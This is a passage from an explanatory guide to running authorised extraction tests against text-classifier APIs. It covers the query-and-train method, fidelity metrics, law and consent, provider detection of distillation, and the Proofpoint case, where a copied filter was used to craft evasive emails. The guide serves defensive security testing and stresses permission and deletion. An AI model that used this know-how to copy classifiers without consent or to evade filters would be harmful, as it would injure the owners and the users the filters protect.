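# Testing whether a deployed text classifier can be copied through its API: permission, data splits, failed calls and query costs

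## What an extraction test is and what it measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate mail. Many companies run a classifier on their own servers and let customers use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. An extraction test measures how closely an outsider with only API access could reproduce the classifier. The test team sends texts to the deployed classifier, trains a second model on the answers, and counts how often the two models assign the same class to texts the second model was not trained on.

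Researchers call the attack behind the test "model extraction" or "model stealing". Two surveys, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), use "target model" for the deployed classifier and "substitute model" for its imitation. "The copy" is a shorter name for the substitute.

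### What an outsider sees

Each request to the API contains a message, and the reply contains at least a class. A spam filter that receives "Your parcel is waiting, pay the fee here" might return only the word "spam", which is a hard label. It might instead return a probability for every class, such as 0.97 for spam and 0.03 for legitimate mail. These scores are also called soft labels. They give an outsider more information, because the hard label is the same for a message scored at 0.97 and one scored at 0.51. According to *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting APIs that return scores, a copy trained on full scores needs far fewer examples than one trained on hard labels.

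The texts used to copy a classifier can be nonsense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) sent a sentiment classifier the string "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973", and it returned "positive" with a probability of 98.59 percent. An outsider can therefore generate as many texts as they want, and each reply gives them another labelled example.

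Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call a model white-box if users may download it and run it locally, and black-box if they can only reach it through a prediction interface. A tester with black-box access cannot see the target's weights (the numbers set by training), architecture or training texts, but may still know something about the model. Tramèr and colleagues allow for an adversary who knows the type of model, and Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, report their main results for copies with the same architecture as the target.

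*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what an extraction attack needs: an endpoint that takes queries, a way to write valid inputs, a large enough query budget, outputs to learn from, and a computer on which to train. An ordinary customer of a text API already has most of these, so the open question is how good a copy the customer could train within the query budget.

### The five steps

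1. Choose the texts. The team gathers texts that nobody has labelled. They may resemble the messages that the target handles every day, or come from somewhere unrelated, such as Wikipedia. The team also reserves some texts at this point and keeps them out of all training.
2. Collect the answers. The team sends its texts to the target and stores each one with the reply. The target thereby does the labelling that would otherwise take human annotators.
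3. Train the substitute. The team adjusts its own model until the model's output for each text lies close to the target's answer. Put formally, it looks for the model with the lowest total loss over the pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the target's answer to the text *x* and the loss is a penalty for departing from that answer. A public language model that already handles English makes a good starting point, and it need not share the target's architecture.
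4. Compare the two models on unseen texts. Both classify the reserved texts, and the team counts the matches. A count on the training texts would flatter the copy, which may simply have memorised the answers.
5. Report agreement against cost. The share of matches means little until the reader knows what an attacker would have to spend to reach it.

The last step pairs two numbers because quoting only the copy's rate of agreement with the target would give an owner the wrong idea of the risk. In a 2019 result, Krishna and colleagues copied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. With 9,427 queries, at an estimated price of $5.42, the copy gave the target's answer to 72.5 percent of the test questions. With fifty times as many queries, at $516.05, it matched the target on 84.7 percent.

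The steps can be repeated. In Pal and colleagues' procedure, the partly trained substitute classifies the texts that remain in the pool, a selection rule uses those predictions to choose the next batch to send to the target, and training resumes with the target's new answers.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of texts on which a model gives the class that human annotators gave. Agreement is the share of texts on which the copy and the target give the same class; many papers call it fidelity. Take *N* texts, and for each text *x* with number *i* write *y* for the annotators' class, *f* for the target's class and *f̂* for the copy's. Then

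$$\text{Accuracy of the copy} = \frac{\#\{\,i : \hat f(x_i)=y_i\,\}}{N}$$

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\#\{\,i : \hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\,\}}{N}$$

The sign # means "the number of", so the top of each fraction is the number of texts on which the two classes in the braces are the same. The second formula does not use the annotators' class, so a team can measure agreement without paying anyone to label texts, and a match counts even when both models are wrong.

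Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the target makes mistakes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that a faithful copy should repeat the target's errors, while an accurate one should avoid them.

The accuracies of a target and its copy don't determine how often the two agree. Suppose the target is wrong on 10 of 100 texts and the copy on 12, so their accuracies are 90 and 88 percent. With two classes, the models agree where both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement depends on how many of their mistakes fall on the same texts. They agree on 78 texts if they share no mistakes and on 98 if the copy makes all 10 of the target's mistakes.

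| Both wrong | Only the target wrong | Only the copy wrong | Both right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 78 | 78 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 83 | 88 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 88 | 98 |

Each shared mistake removes two disagreements, one from the target's mistakes and one from the copy's. Agreement is therefore 78 + 2*k*, where *k* is the number of shared mistakes, and *k* cannot exceed 10 because the target makes only 10. The copy's accuracy is 88 percent in every row. With three or more classes, the minimum and maximum agreement are still 78 and 98, but two models can be wrong on the same text in different ways, so agreement with ten shared mistakes can be anywhere between 88 and 98.

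The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the overlap in mistakes from published figures. The sentiment classifier that Krishna and colleagues attacked was right on 93.1 percent of the test sentences. Their copy, trained on the classifier's answers to Wikipedia sentences, was right on 91.4 percent, and the two agreed on 94.9 percent. Both models must therefore have been wrong on the same 5.2 percent or so of the sentences, so the copy repeated roughly three quarters of the target's errors. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 0.6 percent. Some of the overlap surely comes from sentences that would mislead any model, so a test also needs a control model trained without the target's answers.

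When the same team trained a copy on hard labels alone, agreement fell only from 94.9 to 94.2 percent. This small drop is somewhat at odds with the large advantage that *Caliber* claims for full scores. A likely explanation is the large query budget, since full scores may have added little after 67,349 queries.

The two measures can also rank copies differently. On the yes-or-no questions, the copy trained on hard labels had slightly lower accuracy than the one trained on probabilities (66.0 against 66.8 percent) but slightly higher agreement (73.0 against 72.5 percent). These gaps may be noise, but the choice of measure would still determine which attack ranked first in a results table. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both measures and say the copy's accuracy is only meaningful when compared with the target's. A copy with 88 percent accuracy is close to a target with 90 percent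 but far below one with 99 percent.

Agreement between a copy and its target is always measured on a particular set of texts. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define it over a specified distribution of inputs, and they call a copy "functionally equivalent" only if it matches the target on every possible input. Counting matches on a sample cannot establish functional equivalence. They also prove that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights, so no efficient general method is known.

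A side experiment by Krishna and colleagues shows how much the choice of texts matters. They trained the same question-answering model five times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test questions, the five models' answers matched closely, scoring 90.4 out of 100 for word overlap. The score fell to 53.0 on questions built from scrambled Wikipedia text and 41.2 on random words. A copy's high agreement with its target on everyday messages is therefore poor evidence that the two agree on strange ones. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether copies with high agreement behave like their targets, using fairness as one of its measures.

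### Why an owner wants the figure

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extraction: economic theft and reconnaissance for a later attack. A rival with a good copy can serve customers without ever paying for the original again. Tramèr and colleagues note that this harms a provider that recovers its training costs by charging per query. The measure that matters to this rival is the copy's accuracy, since reproducing the target's mistakes has no commercial value.

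An attacker who wants to get a fraudulent message past a filter can also use the copy for practice, studying it offline as much as he likes, at no charge and without sending the provider any more requests. *Model Extraction*, a short briefing from the American research institute RAND, compares such copies to "training ranges" where attackers look for weaknesses before they turn to the original. For this use, how often the copy agrees with the target, including on the target's mistakes, matters more than how accurate it is, because a message that gets past the copy is useful only if it also gets past the target.

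Agreement is still only indirect evidence about evasion. Oliynyk and colleagues define a separate measure, transferability, for how often inputs crafted to fool the copy also fool the target. They gathered 12 papers on image classifiers that report it and found that the settings differed too much for a fair comparison of the scores. For the owner of a spam filter, 95 percent agreement is a reason for concern, but it does not measure how often evasive messages would get through.

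Two other attacks are easy to confuse with extraction. Recovering training data means inferring which texts a model learned from, or what they contained, and it doesn't produce a working classifier. Stealing a weights file means taking the original model from the owner's storage, so the thief doesn't need to query the API or train a copy.

### Where the method comes from

Research on adversaries who query classifiers began with spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a sender who submits messages to a filter and learns only whether it flags each one. The sender's goal was "not to perfectly model the classifier" but to find effective messages that would get through, within a reasonable number of queries. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues made the copy itself the goal and tested their attacks on the services of Amazon and BigML, against models they had trained in their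 own accounts. Their simplest attack recovers a model by solving equations. In logistic regression, a basic classifier that gives each of *d* input features a weight, every returned probability supplies one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to recover the whole model. On Amazon, 650 queries produced a copy of a digit recogniser that matched the original on every input they tried. Deep networks generally can't be solved this way, so later work mostly trains an imitation instead. Pal and colleagues did this in 2019 for small neural text classifiers, which they queried with text from Wikipedia. Later that year, Krishna and colleagues extended the attack to classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text and released publicly. Because the copy could also start from BERT, it had BERT's general knowledge of English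 before the first query, and even random sequences of words were enough to train a copy of a sentiment classifier to 90.1 percent accuracy.

Much of the newer work concerns models that generate text. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same set-up, with a prompt in place of the message and generated text in place of the class. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks that use only the target's released text, and it still scores the copies on behavioural fidelity as well as general capability. Text classifiers have had less systematic attention. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers, and judged the work in other fields too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate an attack. A team testing a text classifier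 today has precise definitions but few comparable results to check its own against.

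## Permission, law and ethics before the first call

An extraction test and an extraction attack use the same API calls and the same training run, and both produce a working copy of the classifier. They differ in whether the owner has consented and in what the tester has agreed to do with the copy. A team has to settle both before it sends any calls, including the few trial calls that developers habitually make with a new API key.

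### Who can give permission

Permission is simplest when a team tests its own employer's model. An engineer who runs the classifier can usually issue a key, but the test puts a copy of a company asset on a laptop or a rented server, so consent should come from someone responsible for the product and its security. The employer's consent may also not be enough, because some classifiers are a thin layer over a language model that another company supplies. Every test call then reaches the supplier too, and the answer is partly the supplier's output. If the supplier's terms forbid training on outputs, the team also needs the supplier's written consent. A cloud company that only rents out the computers has less interest in the answers, but it may have its own rules on security testing and unusual traffic, so the team should ask first to avoid having its account suspended.

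A contractor needs the client's signature and must also know what the client owns. Suppose a company buys a spam filter from a vendor and offers it to customers under its own name. The company controls the website and the accounts, but the vendor owns the model, and only the vendor can agree to have it copied. The contractor should ask the client to state in writing who owns the classifier and which suppliers have agreed to the test. Using accounts that the client opens for the test is also safer, because a contractor who opens one agrees to the provider's terms and may break them even with the client's permission.

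A researcher testing a third party's model cannot rely on an employer or client for permission and must get it from the model's owner. An unanswered email does not count as permission.

An API key or a paid account does not give a tester permission to copy the classifier. A key identifies the customer and lets the provider bill them for predictions, usually under terms that limit how the predictions can be used. According to Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, major AI providers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing systems. Opening an account makes the tester's access lawful, but the tester also accepts that ban.

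### What the authorisation should contain

Permission should be in writing, because a manager's verbal approval is hard to prove when the owner's security staff call at night. The document should specify at least the following:

| Item | What the document should fix |
|---|---|
| Signatories | The classifier's owner, and any supplier or host whose terms the test would otherwise break |
| Endpoint and version | The exact address the team may call and the model version behind it |
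| Accounts and network addresses | Every account, key and IP address that the team will use |
| Dates | The first and last day, and any hours to avoid |
| Calls | The maximum number in total and the maximum rate |
| Permitted texts | The allowed sources, and whether texts may contain personal or confidential data |
| Emergency contact | A person on each side who can be reached while calls are running |
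| Stop conditions | The events that end the test, and who may order a stop |
| Defences | Whether the owner's measures against extraction stay on during the test |
| The copy | Who may hold it, where, until what date, and what the team may publish |

The document should also explicitly permit the team to train a model on the classifier's answers. A general approval for penetration testing (probing a system for weaknesses) may cover the calls without mentioning the copy, which is the part an owner is most likely to object to later.

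The cap on calls should include retries, because every call uses the owner's servers even if it returns no usable answer. The cap also limits the damage if a faulty script keeps sending the same batch. If the owner replaces the model during the test, they may not have agreed to testing of the new version, so the team should ask for a written extension.

The authorisation needs only enough technical description, and enough of the rules for pausing and stopping, for a stranger to tell whether it covered a given call. The full description belongs in the specification, and the working rules belong with the instructions for making calls.

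### What the law says

A US provider's most direct tool against an unauthorised tester is a contract claim. Tiwari thinks the provider has a viable claim against a customer who breaks the ban on training. The ban usually covers *competing* systems, and a tester could argue that a copy that will be deleted competes with nobody. The strength of that argument depends on the wording of the provider's terms, so someone has to read them. A contract also binds only those who accepted it. Tiwari regards this as a serious weakness against large-scale copying, since a company that buys the answers second-hand may have broken no agreement. The same rule also works against testers, because a client cannot waive rights that its supplier holds under a separate contract.

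Copyright gives the classifier's owner little protection. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and Tiwari concludes that a model's answers are not protected. A one-word answer such as "spam" would probably not qualify anyway. Copyright can still apply to the texts the team sends, so the team should be able to show where they came from. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California found that training on legitimately obtained books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

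Trade secret law is less settled. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current legislation protects machine learning models as trade secrets and that an owner loses this protection if the model leaks, so an owner has good reason to care where a test copy ends up. In the United States, it is an open question whether someone who trains a copy through a paid API has misappropriated a secret. The nearest precedent Tiwari offers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website and built a competing service. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the court reasoned that "using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data" could be improper, and in 2024 it affirmed that this scraping was. An API customer is in a better position than those defendants because the provider has expressly agreed to automated queries,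 and the defendants had also copied part of Compulife's copyrighted code. But an extraction test also collects a large amount of data automatically, and that scale can count against the tester.

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court read the second prohibition narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who queries a classifier for a forbidden purpose has probably not committed an offence under the Act. Tiwari reaches the same conclusion about anyone with a valid key and a paid subscription. However, the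 Court left open whether a limit that exists only in a contract can ever make access unauthorised.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind private parties, who can also sue under the Act.

Two bills before Congress address distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April 2026, and the BLADE Act, introduced in August, cover only foreign adversaries and foreign entities of concern, so neither would settle what one American company may do to another's model.

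In the United Kingdom, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* protects computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anyone who is. A paying customer has consent to send texts and receive classes, so a prosecutor would have to argue that extraction is another kind of access, to which the owner never agreed. That argument looks hard to win when the calls are ordinary, but if it succeeded, the researcher could not rely on good faith, because the Act contains no defence for research.

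Computer Weekly reports that the security minister has pledged a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), a transcript of a Commons committee, records that in February 2026 the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed a clause that would have required the government to review the need for such a defence within twelve months. In May the government included the reform in its National Security Bill.

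The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plan, that the defence would apply only to scanning of internet-facing systems. It would cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold. They would have to do the work in person and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. An extraction test does not fit these limits, because sending thousands of classification requests is not scanning, and a tester who must stop at the first sign that a model can be copied cannot measure how well it can be copied. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. A campaign group that welcomed the bill told The Record that what mattered was whether the final text would contain a clear and workable defence.

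Real messages often contain names, addresses and complaints, so a team that sends them to another company's classifier is disclosing personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart require the team to have a lawful basis for doing so, and a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. They also require the team to use no more personal data than its purpose needs. Training a copy may need none, since Wikipedia sentences and even random words have produced useful copies of sentiment classifiers. But measuring how often the copy agrees with the original on everyday messages requires text that resembles them. A contractor can ask the client to strip identifying details from a sample before handing it over.

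### Safe harbours and whether they cover extraction

A safe harbour is an organisation's public promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The most relevant current offer is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January by HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes through which organisations invite outsiders to look for security flaws. Organisations that adopt it agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work, and not to sue. The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so a company that resells a vendor's classifier cannot use it to protect a researcher from the vendor.

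Extraction is at best on the edge of what the document covers. HackerOne's examples of protected work are probing model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness issues. The document does not mention copying a model, though a researcher might argue that a classifier's answers to 50,000 texts are "model behaviour". Adopting it also leaves a programme's existing scope unchanged. HackerOne advises researchers to clarify borderline conduct before engaging in it, which here means asking the programme explicitly whether a participant may train a model on the answers and keep that model.

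Older promises fit extraction tests less well. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing or investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability", and OpenAI invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws under the rules of its bug bounty programme. A classifier that outsiders can copy through its normal interface has no flaw in the ordinary sense, since it answers queries as its owner intended. Anyone who relied on such a promise for an extraction test would need it to be interpreted broadly.

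Some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach. HackerOne suggests that a clear statement of consent in the written authorisation may also help to show that a tester's access was not one.

### How a test looks from the provider's side

Providers have had reason to be suspicious of bulk querying this year. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). According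 to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used, such as request metadata and matching network addresses, without publishing the records. The advisory's dates also don't quite fit, since it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025. But a tester can still learn from these documents what providers now treat as an attack, whoever is right about DeepSeek.

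Anthropic says that a single prompt may look harmless, but that a campaign is marked by massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and the content most valuable for training. An extraction test of a text classifier has all of these features, because a script sends thousands of texts to one endpoint and the team has chosen texts whose answers make good training data. The agencies also advise providers to monitor new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, as an account opened for a test may well do.

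Academic experiments and real cloning campaigns also overlap in query volume. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that a single campaign sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests, and that Google blamed such cloning on companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. The largest attack by Krishna and colleagues on a question-answering model took about 470,000 queries. A classification request costs and reveals far less than a long chat exchange, but a monitor that only counts requests would rank the academic experiment above the campaign.

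An honest explanation afterwards that the test was research may not help much, because an impostor would say roughly the same thing. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because these were among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Listing the test's accounts and network addresses in the authorisation lets the owner's monitoring staff tell the test apart from a real attack in the same week.

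Unannounced testing can also ruin the measurement. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with the same aim. A tester who triggers such a defence may train on altered answers without knowing it. If the copy then agrees poorly with the target, the tester can't tell whether the classifier is hard to copy or the defence altered the answers. A team with permission can ask the owner whether a defence is active, and can run the test once with it on and once with it off.

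### Testing without the owner's consent

Some researchers object that requiring the owner's consent lets owners block unfavorable findings. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws, and that without such research nobody knows whether deployed systems are safe. The argument has some force for text classifiers. A vendor that sells a spam filter to hospitals has little incentive to publish how cheaply an outsider could copy it, and the hospitals that depend on the filter have no easy way to find out.

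Extraction fits this argument less well than most safety research does. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice ends up with only a report, while one who succeeds at extraction also has a copy of the model. That copy is what a thief would want, and the owner has to trust a stranger to look after it. Even if the copy is poor, the owner's staff may spend days on what they take for an attack.

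The public also doesn't learn much from another unauthorised copying test, because researchers have known for a decade that outsiders can copy models through prediction APIs. Such a test is informative mainly when the owner has said that its classifier is an exception. The public has more right to know things like whether a moderation filter treats some dialects more harshly than others, and researchers can test that by querying the model without copying it.

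The public-interest argument does support a legal exemption with conditions. Tiwari wants Congress to restrict large-scale extraction but exempt legitimate research, interoperability testing and competitive benchmarking. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. A researcher can argue for such an exemption without first copying anyone's model.

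### When the owner refuses

A refusal should end the test on that endpoint. It may also weaken the legal position of a tester who continues. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it continued after Facebook told it to stop. A tester who continues after a clear refusal risks being compared with that company, although the case predates *Van Buren* and an owner who declines a test has not necessarily closed the tester's account.

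The team can instead train its own classifier for the same task on public labelled data and put it behind a local API. This replica should resemble the real service as far as the public documentation allows, with the same classes, text length limit and output type (hard labels or probabilities). The team then runs the whole extraction test against the replica. It should not tune the replica by sending texts to the real service and comparing answers, because that would itself be a small extraction. Nobody outside the vendor knows the true architecture, so it helps to build two or three replicas with different architectures and see how much the results vary.

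Tramèr and colleagues set a good precedent by attacking their own models on Amazon and BigML. A team that does the same today still has to check the platform's terms, even though the model is its own.

Testing a replica limits what the team may claim. The team can report how closely a copy agreed with a classifier of this type, trained on these data and returning this kind of answer, after a certain number of calls. It cannot give an agreement figure for the vendor's product, and a headline naming the vendor would mislead. The vendor may run several models together, update them daily or alter its answers, and the replica will reproduce these practices only if the team has guessed them correctly.

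### The Proofpoint case

Such details mattered in an attack on Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, which the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented in 2019 at DerbyCon, a hacker conference. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records the steps. The researchers discovered that the product left its scores in email headers, the lines of technical information that accompany each message. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it was related to the spam and phishing scores. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email, ignoring word order. With this copy on their own computer, they worked out which words raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious emails that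 received good scores from the real system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added the problem to its database of known software vulnerabilities on 30 March 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) states that someone who collects the scores can build a "copy-cat" classification model and use it to craft emails that score well. This is a rare example of a copied text classifier with an official vulnerability number, although the scores leaked through email headers rather than a prediction API.

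In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that every version of Email Protection was affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers ran a second engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.

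MITRE reports that the emails bypassed the real system, which is hard to reconcile with Proofpoint's statement that the score did not decide which emails were blocked. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of delivery than MITRE implies. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but only it knew how the score was used. The copy was evidently good enough to find words that changed the score, but neither side reports how often it matched the original.

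Proofpoint's customers gained from the disclosure. The company told them how to stop the system from sending bounce messages with scores attached in reply to emails sent to nonexistent recipients. It also let them remove the score header. Either step gives a copier less to learn from, but copying is still possible because a sender who can find out which emails get through still receives a hard label for each one.

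The way the researchers published is harder to recommend. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) released their code with the scored datasets and described the code's purpose as "creating a copy-cat model for abuse". Anyone who downloaded the data could train a copy without sending any email. Neither the NIST entry nor Proofpoint's response mentions that the researchers privately warned the company beforehand.

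### Disclosing the result and deleting the copy

A team that has copied a classifier should report to the owner first, even when it tested a third party's model under a safe harbour. The report should say how often the copy agrees with the target, how many calls the team made and what form the answers took, because the owner can act on those details. The team should also give the owner time to reply before publishing anything. Proofpoint's reply contained facts that no outsider could have known, such as the role of the interim score, and the researchers could have taken account of them if they had sent a draft in advance. The public version can then describe the method and the measurements, but it doesn't need to include the copy or the target's answers.

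A team that deletes its copy but keeps 50,000 texts labelled with the target's classes can train the copy again in an afternoon. The deletion clause should therefore cover the copy, the stored answers, every intermediate version saved during training, and any duplicates in backups, shared folders and rented machines. Until they are deleted, the copy and the stored answers belong in encrypted storage that only the people named in the authorisation can open. Nobody should upload the copy to a public model library or use it for another project.

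A sensible time to delete the files is a fixed period after the owner accepts the report. The last day of testing would be too early, because the owner may still want to question the result or measure whether a fix has worked, and an auditor cannot check an agreement figure without the predictions behind it. The team can keep the final counts and the log of calls, without the target's answers, for longer. Whoever deletes the files should list what they deleted and from which machines, and send the owner a signed copy.

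## Specifying the test: access, assumptions and a pilot run

After the team gets written permission, it writes a specification of the target, the attacker the test imitates, and the result that will count as a successful copy. It does this before collecting any data. If it leaves these points open, it will end up settling them after seeing the results, and readers won't be able to tell whether anyone who pays for API access could reach 90 percent agreement, or only someone who knows how the owner built the model.

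The numbers from here on come from an invented example. A company sells an API that classifies customer messages as "other", "question" or "complaint". On everyday traffic, the classifier labels 60 percent of messages "other", 30 percent "question" and 10 percent "complaint", and it returns a probability for each class. An account may make up to 10 calls a second. The company charges $1 per 1,000 billing units, and a unit covers up to 1,000 characters, so a message of 1,001 characters uses two.

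### What to record about the target

The first entry is the list of classes, with the owner's definition of each. "My parcel is late, where is it?" could be a question or a complaint, and anyone who labels messages for the control model needs to know which the owner intended. Outsiders have trouble working this out from the classifier's answers, so asking the owner is quicker and gives a better answer. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what the labels of five text classifiers meant when each returned only a hard label. They did well on an emotion classifier, describing its "joy" class as "joy, cheerfulness". But they described a spam filter's legitimate mail as "brightness, cleanliness" and its spam as "irrationality, trustlessness".

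The team should also decide whether the test covers every class. A rival might want a copy that only finds complaints, and a partial copy may be easier to make. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers in which copies that covered only some classes scored higher than full copies made with the same number of queries.

The team records whether the API returns the probability of every class or only the highest, and to how many decimal places. It also records the maximum input length and what happens to longer texts, since some services reject them and others silently classify only the first part. The team lists the supported languages too, because a classifier trained on English will still return a class for a message in Polish.

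Attackers can often collect thousands of answers even when an API has a rate limit, although RAND gives the absence of such limits as a reason why they can. The invented example's limit of 10 calls a second allows 864,000 calls a day. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and 50,000 calls would take 83 minutes at that limit. A daily or monthly cap would restrict an attacker far more, so the team should ask whether one exists.

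The version identifier shows which model gave each answer. If the API doesn't return one, the team can ask the owner for the current model's release date and for notice of any change. The team should also ask whether the classifier learns from the messages it receives, since thousands of test messages could then change the model being tested.

#### Active defences

The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* lists query limits, altered outputs, watermarking and fingerprinting as defences to test. Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to help an owner prove later that someone copied the model, so they may have little effect on agreement, while altered outputs can affect it directly. Traffic monitoring should also be tested. It may need a window of many requests to detect an attack, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026).

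*Caliber* describes a defence that a tester could easily miss. The provider adds random noise to the classifier's internal scores, but only for accounts it has flagged. Mild noise mostly distorts the probabilities of the less likely classes. Stronger noise also changes the predicted class for some texts, and the provider controls what share. Because a wrongly flagged customer gets worse answers but keeps the account, the provider can flag accounts more readily, and a test account is a likely candidate. Sending the same text twice doesn't rule out the defence, because in one version the noise depends only on the text, so both replies are identical.

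Suppose the invented company used such a defence, which changed the class in 8 percent of answers. A perfect copy of the underlying classifier would then match only 92 percent of the answers that the test account received, and a very good copy could miss a 90 percent threshold for this reason alone. The authorisation already records whether defences stay on during the test. The specification should also list the defences and state whether each can change the class or only the probabilities.

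#### Compute and logging

The team needs enough computing power for 25 training runs: five of the substitute at each of four query-set sizes, plus five of the control model. It should check that it can complete them all before it promises a curve of agreement against cost.

For each call, the log should record an identifier for the text, the time, the status code, the full reply, the response time, the number of characters, the version of the target and whether the call was a retry. The full reply is needed because a script that saves only the winning class loses the probabilities, and the team would have to pay for the same calls again to get them.

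#### The success criterion

In the invented test, extraction succeeds if the copy agrees with the target on at least 90 percent of the everyday messages in the held-out set and its agreement rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than the control model's.

The second condition is there because a model can agree with the target without learning from its answers. A program that answers "other" to every message agrees with the invented target 60 percent of the time. If the control model reaches 87 percent, a copy at 90 percent has gained only 3 points from the target's answers, and the test has not shown extraction as the specification defines it. The owner may still want to know that anyone can reach 87 percent without calling the API.

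A copy could also reach exactly 90 percent agreement without ever labeling a message "complaint", if it matched the target on every message in the other two classes. Such a copy would be useless to a rival who wanted to find unhappy customers. The team should commit in advance to reporting agreement for each class as well as overall agreement.

Neither threshold comes from a published standard. The owner should choose both by considering what a copy of a given quality would let someone do, and should also set a query budget, which is the most queries the attacker may send to reach them. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish this budget from the number of queries an attack needs before the copy stops improving, which the test measures.

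### Four assumptions about the attacker

The same target can look safe or exposed depending on what the test assumes the attacker knows, and researchers have often left this vague. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers and analysed the 47 on image classifiers. They found that only a few defined the attacker explicitly, and that some of those reported experiments that didn't fit the definition. They had to work out most of the assumptions from the experimental set-ups.

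The review sorted the 47 papers by the attacker's data, the detail of the target's outputs, and whether the copy had the same architecture as the target. This gives 24 combinations, of which a quarter had no papers and none had more than 11. Since the review treats two attacks as comparable only within the same combination, most of the published figures can't be compared with each other.

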